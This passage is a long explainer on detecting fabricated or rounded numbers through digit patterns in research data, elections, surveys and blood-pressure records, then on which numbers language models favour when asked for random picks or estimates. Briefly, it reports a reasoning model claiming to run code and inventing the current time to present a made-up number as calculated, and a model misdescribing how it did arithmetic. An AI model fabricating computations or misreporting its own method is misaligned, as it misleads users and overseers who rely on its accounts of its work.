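The leading-digit test gave one apparent false alarm, while the second-digit test picked out only the retracted papers. The retracted data sets were much larger, which made significant results more likely, but their ECPs suggest they also departed further from the law. Still, the known fault in both data sets was unexplained duplicate values. Their leading digits were also lower on average than Benford's law predicts, whereas someone who spread leading digits evenly would have made them higher. The test therefore detected bad data, but not necessarily numbers someone had made up one at a time.

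Digits can also reveal computer-generated fakes. Bradshaw and Payne (2021), in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, took measurements of 17,156 genes from each of 100 tumour samples and used three computer routines to create fake samples. They trained several classifiers to tell real from fake. One routine built each fake by picking real values for each gene at random from different patients. On these fakes, the best accuracy was 74 percent when classifiers used the measurements themselves, and 99 percent when they used only how often each digit appeared in the first two decimal places. Always answering "real" would have scored 67 percent.

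That result is less general than it sounds, because Bradshaw and Payne trained each classifier on labelled fakes from the same routine it had to detect. They also looked for real fraudulent data to test, but couldn't find enough usable data. Their study shows that a known method of fabrication can leave a recognisable digit pattern, but detecting an unknown method is harder.

### Last digits in vote counts

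Elections are a harder test because people have strong reasons to cheat and the truth is often disputed. Beber and Scacco first checked the last digits of vote counts from 5,976 wards in Sweden's 2002 election, which nobody suspected of fraud. All ten digits were about equally common.

They then examined handwritten result sheets from Nigeria's Plateau state for the 2003 presidential election, in which observers reported widespread fraud. Far too many counts ended in 0. Chance would produce last digits this uneven less than once in 10,000 times for the main opposition party's votes, the total votes and the number of registered voters, and about once in 100 times for the governing party's votes.

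Beber and Scacco give several reasons to doubt that the officials simply rounded out of laziness rather than fraud. For example, if officials had counted honestly and rounded only the totals, the party votes would often fail to add up to them, but sheets with suspicious digits did not have more addition errors than others. They suggest that some officials picked a round total first and then made up party votes to match it.

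In Senegal's 2000 presidential election, which most observers considered clean, last digits looked normal (*p* = 0.45 and 0.80 for the two groups of counts tested). In the disputed 2007 election, they were uneven (*p* = 0.001 and 0.002), and 0 was again the most common. If the extra zeros came from honest officials habitually rounding, they should have appeared in 2000 too, although counting practices could have changed in between.

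The Nigerian evidence depends mostly on those zeros, because the other last digits did not differ significantly from an even spread (*p* = 0.11). Beber and Scacco had also expected invented counts to contain too few repeated digits, as in the experiments, but found no shortage. The test therefore mainly detected heaping in Nigeria, not the subtler habits of people trying to look random. Mack and Stoetzer, in *Detecting election fraud*, later tested the last-digit method and concluded that it cannot reliably identify fraud.

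### Whole-number percentages

Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, looked for round percentages in Russian election results. Polling stations there report only counts, but turnout and the winner's share can be calculated from them. If officials were aiming for an attractive turnout such as 70 percent, more stations than expected by chance should have percentages that are almost exactly whole numbers.

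A percentage counted as whole if it was within 0.05 points of a whole number. That window covers one-tenth of all possible values, so the chance that at least one of a station's two percentages is whole should be about 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, but this baseline is wrong for small stations. At a station with exactly 100 registered voters, for example, every possible turnout is a whole percentage.

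To find how many whole percentages chance and station size would produce, Kobak and colleagues simulated each election 10,000 times. They kept each station's number of voters and gave every simulated voter a probability of turning out equal to the station's reported turnout. They simulated votes for the winner in the same way. At a station with 1,000 voters and 60 percent turnout, the simulated turnout typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to blur any peak at exactly 60 percent.

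In 2000 and 2003, the number of whole percentages in the real results fell within the simulated range. In each of the five later elections examined, up to 2012, the real results had more whole percentages than any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was around 1,000 stations in most years and almost 2,000 in 2008, out of more than 90,000. Percentages halfway between whole numbers showed no such excess.

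Innocent rounding doesn't explain the excess well. At a station with 974 registered voters, the turnout closest to 70 percent takes 682 voters, which is not a round number. The excess also shrank only slightly when Kobak and colleagues left out stations with counts ending in 0. Someone apparently adjusted the counts to produce the percentages. The method can't show that any particular station was fraudulent, though, because thousands would have whole percentages by chance.

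### The dispute over second digits

Leading digits are a poor test of vote counts. If two candidates are nearly tied and most precincts have 800 to 1,200 votes, most of their counts will begin with 4 or 5. The political scientist Walter Mebane therefore proposed testing the second digit, which averages 4.187 under Benford's law.

Deckert and colleagues simulated elections to see whether the average second digit could separate fair results from fraudulent ones. In the fraudulent versions, they moved an average of 15 percent of the loser's votes to the winner. When districts varied in size, the average differed significantly from the 4.187 expected under Benford's law in 57 of 170 fair results and 68 of 170 fraudulent ones. When all districts were the same size, 80 of 102 fair results failed the test, compared with 72 of 102 fraudulent ones.

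Deckert and colleagues also applied the test to real elections in Ukraine. Benford's law predicts an average second digit of 4.187. The Supreme Court threw out the November 2004 presidential runoff, in which officials had added over a million votes, and the country voted again in December under close observation. The average second digit of the turnout figures was 4.22 in November and 4.39 in December, so the cleaner vote looked more suspicious. In the region of Donetsk in 2007, up to 80 percent of the Socialist Party's votes had been transferred from another party. The Socialists' average was 4.08, nearer to the prediction than the other party's 3.66, although the transfer had affected at most about a tenth of that party's votes. Deckert and colleagues called the test's success rate "essentially equivalent to a toss of a coin".

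Mebane (2011), in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, replied that the simulations were bound to fail. They used normal distributions, which generally don't have Benford second digits, and some used precincts of 10,000 or 20,000 voters, far larger than real ones. The 2004 Ukrainian data were county totals, whereas Mebane's method is meant for precincts. These are fair objections to much of the evidence, but the Donetsk figures did come from precincts.

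Mebane agreed with the critics' main point that an average other than 4.187 is not in itself evidence of fraud. Votes for president in Los Angeles deviated strongly in 2000 and 2004, and Mebane considered massive unnoticed fraud there implausible. Mebane argued that the expected average should instead reflect local politics, including strategic voting. That could work in principle, but it gives up the method's main advantage of needing only the vote counts.

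Medzihorsky (2015), in *Election Fraud*, points out that all such tests rely on two assumptions, that analysts know what digits look like in honest data and that digits look different in fraudulent data. For vote counts, the first assumption is much safer with last digits than with second digits. A newer paper, *A novel Benford-based approach for detecting statistical anomalies in precinct-level election data* (2026), also proposes a test based on the last two digits.

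### The size of a value and the way it is written

Benford's law concerns leading digits, which reflect the scale of the values, whereas last-digit tests examine how someone wrote the figures down. Suppose a user asks a language model for the populations of 500 towns. The model could invent every figure and still match Benford's law by giving many towns small populations and a few towns large ones. It might well do so without any information about the towns, because low leading digits are common in the text it learned from.

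If the model instead looked up the true populations and rounded them to the nearest hundred, the leading digits would hardly change, but every last digit would be 0. If a program picked 500 numbers at random between 1,000 and 9,999, the last digits would be about evenly spread, but roughly 11 percent of the numbers would begin with 9, more than twice the share that Benford's law predicts.

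## When people give round numbers, does it mean they did not count?

A heaping test detects rounding. An analyst who uses it to detect numbers that nobody counted has to assume that people give round numbers when they haven't counted, and only then. Researchers can check this assumption in humans by asking people how they arrived at an answer or by comparing the answer with a record made at the time. People who estimate honestly do tend to round, but people who make up data often avoid round numbers, and people who take real measurements often round them.

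### How people answer "how many times" questions

*Strategies for Estimating Behavioural Frequency in Survey Interviews* (Conrad, Brown and Cashman, 1998) reports a telephone survey of 106 Americans. Interviewers asked how often in the past month each person had done everyday things such as using a cash machine, buying petrol or eating ice cream. After each answer, the person explained how they had come up with it. The researchers timed the answers from tape recordings. They sorted 660 answers above zero by method, though they could not classify 18 percent of them.

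| How people reached the answer | Share of answers | Average answer | Extra time per additional event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled each occasion and counted | 27% | 2.3 | 0.84 seconds |
| Recalled a known rate, such as once a week | 15% | 7.8 | none |
| Worked out a rate on the spot | 12% | 11.1 | 0.15 seconds |
| Adjusted a rate for exceptions | 9% | 11.9 | none |
| Used a general impression | 18% | 12.3 | none |

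Only about a quarter of the answers came from counting. People who used a general impression had no number in memory, only a sense that something happened "a lot", which they had to turn into a figure. Their answers were often multiples of 5. Conrad and colleagues suggest that "pretty often" becomes 10 because 10 is a typical quantity, whereas 11 would imply a precision that the person doesn't have.

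The response times support what people said about their methods. Counting took longer when there was more to count, while answering from an impression took about six seconds whether the answer was large or small.

Answers based on rates also heaped, but on 4, 8 and 12, because people multiplied a weekly rate by four. These figures were calculated, if only roughly, and Whipple's index would not detect the pattern. Answers based on an impression were not always multiples of 5. One person who was buying a house reported eight visits to a bank teller because of "going there a lot", though the number alone could suggest a calculation from two visits a week.

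Counted answers were round less often than estimates partly because they were smaller. They averaged 2.3, and none of the numbers from 1 to 4 is a multiple of 5. In earlier experiments by Blair and Burton, which Conrad and colleagues review, people were more likely to count when they had fewer events to recall and more time to answer. Large numbers are therefore more likely to be estimates, whether or not they are round. A fair test of roundness would compare counted and estimated answers of similar size.

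People also round when they say how long ago something happened. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Bradburn found in 1990 that answers such as 14, 21, 30 or 60 days stand for broad periods, and that the gaps between these favoured values widen further back in time. This rounding makes answers less precise and also biases their average. If people choose the nearest of those four values, "30 days ago" covers everything from about 26 to 45 days, so the events they report this way happened about 35 days ago on average.

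### Cigarettes remembered and cigarettes logged

Smokers asked about their daily consumption tend to report multiples of 5, 10 and 20 (an American pack holds 20). Some smokers may ration themselves to a pack a day, in which case the heaps would be genuine. Wang, Shiffman and colleagues (2012) checked this in *Truth and memory* using data from 236 smokers who had recorded each cigarette in an electronic diary as they smoked it. At three clinic visits over about two weeks, the same people recalled how many they had smoked on each day since the previous visit.

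The recalled counts heaped on multiples of 10 and 20, but the diary counts showed practically no heaping, so the heaps came from how people reported their smoking, not how much they smoked. People also rounded less when their memories were fresher. For the day of a clinic visit, 48 percent of recalled counts were multiples of 5, compared with as many as 70 percent for other days.

This is good evidence that heaping can indicate estimation, because the people, the behaviour and the days were the same and only the recording method differed. Smokers could forget to log a cigarette in the diary, but its records agreed well with biological markers of smoking.

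### Treating a round number as a range

Statisticians call data coarse when a report narrows the true value to a range instead of giving it exactly. According to *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026), Heitjan and Rubin introduced a general framework for coarse data in 1991. It treats rounding, heaping, grouping and missing answers as versions of one problem, with missing answers the coarsest because they leave every value possible.

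The analysis is easier when people's tendency to round doesn't depend on the true value. When it does, the analyst has to model the rounding explicitly, as *Coarsened data in small area estimation* (2026) explains. For example, smokers who remember a larger number are more likely to round it.

Wang and colleagues' model has two stages. A smoker first remembers some number *w*, which may be wrong, and then reports it in one of four ways, *g*: exactly, or rounded to the nearest 5, 10 or 20. Someone who remembers 14 cigarettes will report 14, 15, 10 or 20, depending on *g*. The probability of a report *y* adds up all the routes that lead to it:

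$$P(y) = \sum_{(w,g)\,:\,h(w,g)=y} P(w)\,P(g \mid w)$$

where *h(w, g)* is the number that results from rounding *w* in manner *g*. A report of 5, for example, could come from someone who remembers 5 and says so, or from someone who remembers anything from 3 to 7 and rounds to the nearest 5.

With values estimated from the data, a typical smoker who remembers smoking 22 cigarettes has a 28.3 percent chance of reporting that exact number, a 66.3 percent chance of rounding to the nearest 5, and a 5.4 percent chance of rounding to the nearest 10. If the smoker remembers 36, the chance of an exact report falls to 7.8 percent.

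These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a report of 20 is exact. Suppose the probabilities for 22 apply to every remembered count from 10 to 29, and these counts are equally likely. One remembered count leads to 20 by exact reporting, five by rounding to the nearest 5, and about ten by rounding to the nearest 10. The weights are 0.283, 5 × 0.663 and 10 × 0.054, which total about 4.14, so only about 7 percent of reports of 20 come from people who are reporting exactly. About 24 percent come from people who remember 20, because some of the people who round also remember 20.

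The model can't be used to identify which reports those are. *Exposure Effects on Count Outcomes with Observational Data* (2022) gives the example of two smokers who both report 20 cigarettes, one after an exact count and the other after rounding to a pack, with nothing in the data to distinguish them. A model of coarse data can correct an average or estimate the shape of a distribution, but it gives only probabilities for an individual answer.

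The correction works well for the group as a whole. When Wang and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate what the smokers had remembered, the spikes disappeared, and the share of multiples of 5 fell to between 23 and 27 percent. Allowing each person their own tendencies in remembering and rounding helped greatly. Some smokers regularly say "20" no matter how many cigarettes they smoked, and if they make up a large enough share of a study, they can distort estimates of how much consumption varies.

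Even with the rounding removed, the reports were inaccurate. For a typical smoker, the model estimated an average remembered count of 23.2 when the diary showed 20 cigarettes and 25.8 when it showed 30. Lighter smokers overestimated how much they smoked, while heavier smokers underestimated it. An earlier version of the model had assumed that any report not divisible by 5 was correct. The diary data show that this assumption is unsafe, because a smoker who says 23 may have misremembered the count and reported it without rounding.

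### Real measurements that people round

People also round numbers they know exactly. In *The Preference for Approximation*, Solt, Cummins and Palmović give the example of someone whose watch reads 3:27 but who says it is three thirty. This kind of rounding can be common even in professional records, such as those of blood pressure.

*Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* (Kottke, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined 1.54 million readings from 11 American clinics that switched from manual gauges to automated monitors in 2012. Before the switch, 32.8 percent of readings ended in 0. The expected share was 20 percent, because staff were supposed to record the nearest even number. With automated monitors, 12.4 percent of readings ended in 0, compared with an expected 10 percent, because the monitors can give odd numbers too. The share of readings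 ending in 0 fell from 14.6 percent in the first year of automated monitoring to 10.8 percent in the third.

Other comparisons show much the same. In *Examining the effectiveness of telemonitoring with routinely acquired blood pressure data*, both the upper and the lower figure ended in 0 in 11 percent of readings taken at doctors' surgeries, but in only 1.7 percent of readings that patients sent in remotely. Chance alone would give 1 percent. Manual measurement doesn't always lead to heaping, however. *Challenges in standardization of blood pressure measurement at the population level* covers three surveys that used mercury gauges, and only one showed a clear preference for 0. Ayodele, Okunola and colleagues (2012), in *End digit preference in blood pressure measurement in a hypertension specialty clinic*, cite published shares of zeros ranging from 22 to 90 percent, so habits and training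 evidently matter a great deal.

In these records, a heap on 140 may indicate careless work, but it doesn't mean that nobody took a measurement. After the switch in Kottke and colleagues' clinics, the average upper reading jumped by about 5 points, far more than rounding could explain. If some staff always wrote a final 0 and the rest recorded correctly, 16 percent of the manual readings would have to be rounded for 32.8 percent to end in 0. Even if staff always rounded down, by an average of 4 points, the overall average would fall by only about 0.6 points. Most of the difference must have come from something else about how people took or recorded the readings.

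The automated readings also contained too many values of exactly 138, especially among the last readings of a visit for patients with high blood pressure. This is just under 140, a common treatment threshold. Staff may have repeated measurements until one fell below 140, or written down a convenient number. Either way, people can favour a number for what it implies even if it isn't round.

### Invented numbers that are not round

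Someone who makes up data wants the numbers to look like measurements, and so has reason to avoid round figures. Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, studied how people invent such numbers. As Beber and Scacco describe the experiment, 46 people imagined that they ran a state lottery, had lost some of the winning numbers and had to make up random replacements. Each person invented 60 three-digit numbers from the digits 0 to 9, so the group produced 8,280 digits.

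From most to least common, the digits were 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8 and 5. Whipple's index measures how often numbers end in 0 or 5, which were both among the three least common digits. People particularly avoided 0 in the first and last places, although they used it often in the middle. In two other experiments that Beber and Scacco reviewed, people also underused 0 and 5 when trying to be random. If 0 and 5 each made up 8 percent of final digits instead of 10, *W* would be 80, and the numbers would look less rounded than genuine ones on a heaping test.

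These participants were trying to produce random digits, which people who falsify data may not be. Mosimann and colleagues point out that a fabricator must choose the first digits to make the number the right size, but may give the last ones little thought. Invented numbers can therefore have too many final zeros or too few. The suspicious vote counts from Nigeria had too many. Uneven last digits can reveal invention in both cases, but an index that counts only multiples of 5 would miss the invented lottery numbers.

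Software can generate fake numbers that show no digit preference. The research blog Data Colada examined a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer, published in 2012 as evidence that signing an honesty statement at the top of a form makes people more truthful. The file contained two odometer readings for each car. Many of the earlier readings were multiples of 100 or 1,000, as expected when people write down their mileage by hand. Among the later readings, such multiples were no more common than any other number, so customers were apparently as likely to report 17,498 miles as 17,500.

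Thousands of people are unlikely to have stopped rounding all at once. The miles driven between the two readings were also spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers cluster around moderate distances. Data Colada concluded that someone had used a random number generator to create the later readings. Half of the earlier readings also seemed to be copies of the other half with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added, and the copies showed no rounding either. The data can't show who did this. The lack of heaping was informative only because the file also contained readings that people had evidently reported themselves.

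In another case, investigators had physical evidence as well as uneven last digits. The Office of Research Integrity's *Statistical Forensics* describes a researcher's notebook that mixed real and fabricated counts of radioactivity. To get a count, the researcher had to cut a radioactive spot from a sheet and put it in a counting machine. Paper tapes from the machine supported the real entries. The uncut spots, rather than the digits, showed which entries were fabricated, because a spot still on its sheet could not have been counted.

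### Do precise numbers persuade people?

A speaker might choose 37 over 40 because it sounds better informed. Some experiments, including the price-guessing game, suggest that this works. The Association for Psychological Science describes another in which volunteers judged supposed geography experts to be more confident when their answers had more digits. Zhang and Schwarz found that prices such as $29.75 had extra influence, but this depended on the precision being relevant to the task.

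The effect did not carry over to politics. In *Precise performance*, Olsen tested whether citizens rely more on precise figures when they judge how well public services perform. In experiments with 1,505 people, Olsen found "no convincing evidence" that they do. Their evaluations hardly changed with the precision of the numbers, even when Olsen presented the figures as expert judgements that nobody could have manipulated. Olsen studied a new setting rather than repeating the earlier experiments, so the result doesn't overturn them, but it does suggest that any advantage of precise numbers depends heavily on the situation.

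For detection, whether precise numbers persuade people matters less than whether speakers choose them hoping to persuade. A salesperson who believes "37 percent" sounds more credible than "about 40 percent" will say it even if it doesn't sway customers. A language model could learn the same habit from text written by such people, without any intention to persuade.

### From people to language models

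If a model's answers heap more than the true values would, the human evidence supports treating them as coarse, so a reported 50 means a range around 50. Heaping doesn't show that the model failed to count, because it could have computed a figure and then rounded it, as nurses do. If the answers don't heap, they may be counts, but they may also be errors that look precise, like the smoker's 23, or inventions, like the lottery numbers.

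Each of these probably happens at different rates in people and models. People who estimate seem to choose round numbers partly because a precise number would imply more accuracy than they have. A model may imitate that convention when it answers from a rough impression, or it may produce an exact-looking figure because the question asked for one. The survey respondents could explain how they had reached their answers, and their response times supported those explanations. A model's account of its own method is less reliable. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one in a sum that it had worked out differently.

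## Which numbers do language models favour when any answer will do?

When people estimate, they tend to round, but when they try to make numbers look random, they often avoid final zeros and fives. Researchers can ask a language model for a random number to see which numbers it tends to produce when nothing in the question favours any of them. The model invents its answer, but the number isn't rhetorically chosen, because the request doesn't call for a count, a calculation or a lookup. In these studies, a round number is a multiple of 5 or 10.

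### Calculating the probability of every answer

Most researchers ask a model the same question many times and tally the answers. A hundred answers are enough to reveal a strong favourite but too few to study the numbers the model rarely gives. If a model answers 40 once in a thousand times, a hundred answers will usually not include it, and the tally will look the same as if the model never gave that answer. Ansari avoided this problem by calculating the probability of every integer in the range from the model's token probabilities.

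The prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and *N*, with *N* set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. For each integer, a program fed the model the prompt followed by that integer, then multiplied the token probabilities by the probability of stopping there, so that an answer of 17 would not also count towards 1. Many models treat "17" with and without a space in front as different tokens, so the program added the probabilities of the two versions. For one small model, the calculated probability of its most likely number was 57.9 percent, and that number made up 58.7 percent of 5,000 sampled answers.

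The study covered 18 lines of open-weight models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In 15 of them, both the base model and the instruction-tuned model gave usable answers. Base models don't reliably follow requests, so Ansari showed them two worked examples and let them continue the pattern. For this comparison, Ansari began the tuned models' replies with "Answer: " so that they too would give a number next.

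Ansari measured unevenness by the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to other integers to make them all equally likely. In the range 1 to 30, the tuned model had a higher distance than its base version in all 15 pairs. The smallest rise was from 0.145 to 0.260, in SmolLM2-1.7B. The largest was in Google's Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966, where the highest possible value is 0.967. The tuned Gemma model gave 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places, although its base version had given it slightly less than 1 in 30.

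Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten pairs of models and lowered it in five. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, with a probability of 0.178, but the tuned version answered 15 with a probability of 0.993. The most common favourites among tuned models were 3 for the range up to 5, 7 for up to 10, 14 for up to 20, 17 for up to 30, and 42 for up to 100. In each of the three largest ranges, at most 42 percent of the tuned results had the same favourite.

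### Tuned models avoid round numbers

The table shows the probability models gave to round numbers, divided by the share those numbers would get if all integers were equally likely. A value of 1 means no preference. The figures are medians across models and leave out the first and last number of each range.

| Range | Multiples of 10, base | Multiples of 10, tuned | Other multiples of 5, base | Other multiples of 5, tuned |
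|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | – | – | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| 1 to 30 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as expected by chance and somewhat favoured the other multiples of 5. Tuned models almost never chose a multiple of 10. The last row is the most reliable because the shorter ranges contain few round numbers. For example, 10 is the only multiple of 10 left in the range from 1 to 20.

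Tuned models also almost never answered with the first or last number of a range. Base models already gave these endpoints only 30 to 60 percent as often as the average number in between. For the range 1 to 100, Ansari excluded the multiples of 5, the endpoints and each model's favourite number, and found that most tuned models preferred odd numbers to even ones, by a median ratio of about two to one.

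These ratios can be converted roughly to the scale of Whipple's index, where 100 means no preference for or against multiples of 5. Each of the 20 multiples of 5 from 1 to 100 has a fair share of 1 percent. Tuned models gave practically nothing to the ten multiples of 10 (100 is an endpoint) and about 0.16 percent to each of the other ten, for a total of 1.6 percent. This gives an index of about 500 × 0.016 = 8. The same calculation for base models gives about 98. Both figures are illustrations rather than measured indices because they combine medians from different models.

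A heaping test that checks only for an excess of round numbers would miss this pattern. At a rate of 1.6 percent, 100 answers would typically include one or two multiples of 5. Evenly spread answers would include about 20, and the chance of their including two or fewer is less than one in ten million. A test therefore has to check for shortages as well as excesses, although the two can still cancel out in a mixed set of answers.

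A single model's index can also be very far from 8 if the model keeps repeating one answer. In the range 1 to 30, the tuned Gemma 3 4B nearly always answered 17, which gave it an index of about 0. The tuned Gemma 3 1B answered 15 with a probability of 0.997, which gave it an index of almost 500.

### Favourites in better-known models

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked each of six widely used models 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100.

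| Model | Favourite | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

A fair random generator would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 tries, so even GPT-5.4 fell well short. None of the favourites is a multiple of 5, which fits Ansari's results for smaller models. DeepSeek's favourite, however, is an endpoint of the range. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls.

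A model's favourite number can depend heavily on how the request is worded. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Olmo 3 7B that had been through only the first stage of instruction tuning. Asked to choose a random number, the model answered 42 in 73 percent of 30 tries. When the same request was put in 30 everyday settings, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket, only 13 percent of the answers were 42, and the most common answer was 3.

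Vo and colleagues did the same with 4,442 requests on subjects from butterflies to Disney films. On average across four models, only about a quarter of the strong favourites stayed the same when the setting changed. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 5, had a strong favourite on 77.7 percent of the requests, so the tendency persists in newer models. But if mentioning a raffle ticket is enough to displace 42, a list of a model's favourite random numbers is unlikely to identify invented figures in its ordinary answers.

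### Seven languages and some imaginary calculations

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, early 2025) reported on 75,600 calls to six models, covering seven languages, three ranges and six settings of temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable token. The favourites were 3 and 4 in the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 in the range 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 in the range 1 to 100. Ansari found much the same for the two smaller ranges, but in the largest range 42 was more common than 37, 47 or 73.

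Some models' choices varied with the language. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 from the range 1 to 10 every time in English, but only 54 percent of the time in Spanish and 34 percent in Japanese. Llama 3.1 favoured 8 in Chinese and Russian.

One of the six models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers, which can make an invented number look calculated. In more than 60 percent of the samples, it proposed using a Python function to get a random number, and in many cases it then reported a result, although it could not run code. In another case, it gave the current time as 3:14:23 PM, divided the 23 seconds by 5 and used the remainder, 3, as the random number. The arithmetic is correct, but the model had no access to the time and had made it up. The final answer also often differed from the number chosen at the end of the reasoning.

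### How people choose

Kubovy and Psotka found that 28.4 percent of people choose 7, and they suggest that people do so to seem spontaneous. On this view, the endpoints 0 and 1 are too obvious, and so perhaps is 5 as the midpoint. The even numbers and the multiples of 3 belong to familiar groups, which leaves 7. The writer Leslie describes two follow-up experiments that fit this explanation and count against the idea that people simply like the number. Only about 17 percent of people chose 7 when Kubovy and Psotka asked for a number from 6 to 15, and the share was similar when they asked for a number from 0 to 9 but casually added "like 7". Others explain the preference by the number's cultural associations, and *A short note on number preference* argues for reconciling that explanation with Kubovy and Psotka's.

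Tuned models only partly match this account. They avoid endpoints, and in the range 1 to 100 most of them prefer odd numbers, but they don't avoid midpoints. In the range 1 to 5, the midpoint, 3, was the favourite in 30 of Ansari's 33 results for tuned models. Models also favour a single answer far more strongly than people do. Leslie cites a test in which the consultancy Springboards asked three models for a number from 1 to 10, 100 times each. The answer was 7 in 92 of GPT's replies, 90 of Claude's and all 100 of Gemini's.

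Kubovy and Psotka's account doesn't mention round numbers, and Ansari found no sign in the work reviewed that people avoid them as the models do. There is some evidence elsewhere that people do. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal online survey in which 200,000 people picked numbers from 1 to 100, and multiples of 10 were the least popular. The people who made up lottery numbers in Mosimann's experiment also avoided final zeros and fives.

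Baird and Noma (1975), in *Psychophysical study of numbers*, asked people to produce numbers within certain limits but did not ask them to be random. In one experiment, people guessed what numbers others would produce. Multiples of 10 and 100 were especially common, and people also favoured multiples of 5, 50 and 500, though less strongly. People therefore seem to avoid round numbers when they want to look random and to favour them otherwise. If models have learned the same distinction, their random picks are a poor guide to whether they round in estimates or advice.

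### Human habit or instruction tuning?

Coronado-Blázquez and Leslie both argue that models copy human preferences from their training text. Results from base models give this some support. In the range 1 to 10, 7 was already the favourite in 11 of Ansari's 16 base results. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected 1,500 answers each from base versions of Llama 3.1 and from four kinds of tuned model built on them. The base models favoured 7 slightly, and the tuned ones much more strongly. The models can't simply be repeating the most common numbers in text because, as Coronado-Blázquez points out, Benford's law would then make 1 the usual answer, and the models hardly ever chose it.

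Pretraining text alone doesn't explain why tuned models avoid round numbers, because base models learned from the same text and don't avoid them. This points to instruction tuning, but Ansari gave the base and tuned models differently formatted prompts, which weakens the comparison.

Jang and colleagues removed that problem by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the model. They subtracted a base model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from those of its tuned version, then added different amounts of this difference back to the base model. For each mixture, they measured how far its answers were from distributions described in the prompt, such as a fair coin or an even choice from 1 to 5. For Qwen2.5, the average distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125 percent of it.

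Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern across OLMo 2's training stages. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model and 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after each of three tuning stages. Extra training without instructions didn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more such training scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model. These results are strong evidence that instruction tuning makes models concentrate on fewer answers. Jang and colleagues did not test why multiples of 10 in particular are chosen less often.

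The examples used for tuning may contain human habits. Ansari suggests this but did not test it, saying that the tuning data were not public for any of the models. The data for one of them, OLMo 2, may have been available, since Jang and colleagues describe its full pipeline as released. Vo and colleagues searched the public tuning data for the newer Olmo 3 and found an example in which a user asks for a random number and the reply is 42. It is one example among about two million, so it may not explain the model's preference. They found no such example for most of the favourites they studied.

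The two explanations are compatible. Training text seems to give models weak preferences, such as the one for 7, and tuning then concentrates the probability on a few answers. The most likely number varies between models, and the base model's most likely number doesn't predict the tuned model's well.

### Many numbers in one reply

The strong favourites largely disappear when a model writes several numbers in one reply. West and Potts found that when models listed ten numbers from 0 to 10, the numbers were spread much more evenly than single answers. But the tuned models most often wrote lists with no repeats, while random lists most often contain three repeats. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), which tested eleven models, also found that asking for a list gives different results from asking for each number separately.

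Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 sequences of random digits from GPT-3.5, a now very old model. Each digit made up between 9.9 and 10.3 percent of the total, so a sample of ordinary size would pass a test for equal digit frequencies. Yet the same digit appeared twice in a row only 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in random sequences and 7.6 percent in sequences by people, who also avoid repeats but much less strongly. A test that counts repeats would therefore detect these sequences even when a digit-frequency test did not.

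Results from Jang and colleagues suggest how models produce such even lists. When they asked GPT-4o for 20 random choices at once, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when they asked for one at a time. But the choices came in almost the same order in every list. The model was apparently composing a list with the right proportions rather than making 20 separate random choices.

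### Three reasons and ten tips

A model also picks a number when it writes a list and the user hasn't said how many items to include. There seems to be no published study of how many items these lists contain, though many readers will have the impression that chatbots often give three reasons or ten tips.

The closest evidence concerns phrasing. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by human experts with 75 by language models on matching topics. The models used tricolon, a run of three parallel words or phrases, at nearly twice the experts' rate. This suggests that models favour threes within sentences, but they could still write lists of any length. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions with lists as answers, reports that models do slightly better when the correct list has exactly three items than when it has more. The question determines the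 length of these lists, so the result doesn't show what length models would choose.

List lengths would be hard to judge with a heaping test even with good data. If a model writes that a war had three causes and then lists three, the number matches the list. It may still be rhetorical, if the model chose three because it sounded right and then produced causes to match.

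## Do language models round when they estimate or judge?

Instruction-tuned models tend to avoid multiples of 5 when asked for a random number, but they use them heavily when asked how sure they are of an answer, how to divide a client's savings or what grade an essay deserves. On scales up to 100, a round number means a multiple of 5. These last three tasks don't call for a count, and no source lists the right answer, so a round reply is a rounded estimate, much like a survey respondent's "10", and rounding it is not fabrication.

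### Stated confidence

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions and state their confidence in each answer as a whole number, normally from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The questions came from three public tests: 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 1,319 maths problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The last three columns of the table give the share of confidence scores that were multiples of 5 on three scales.

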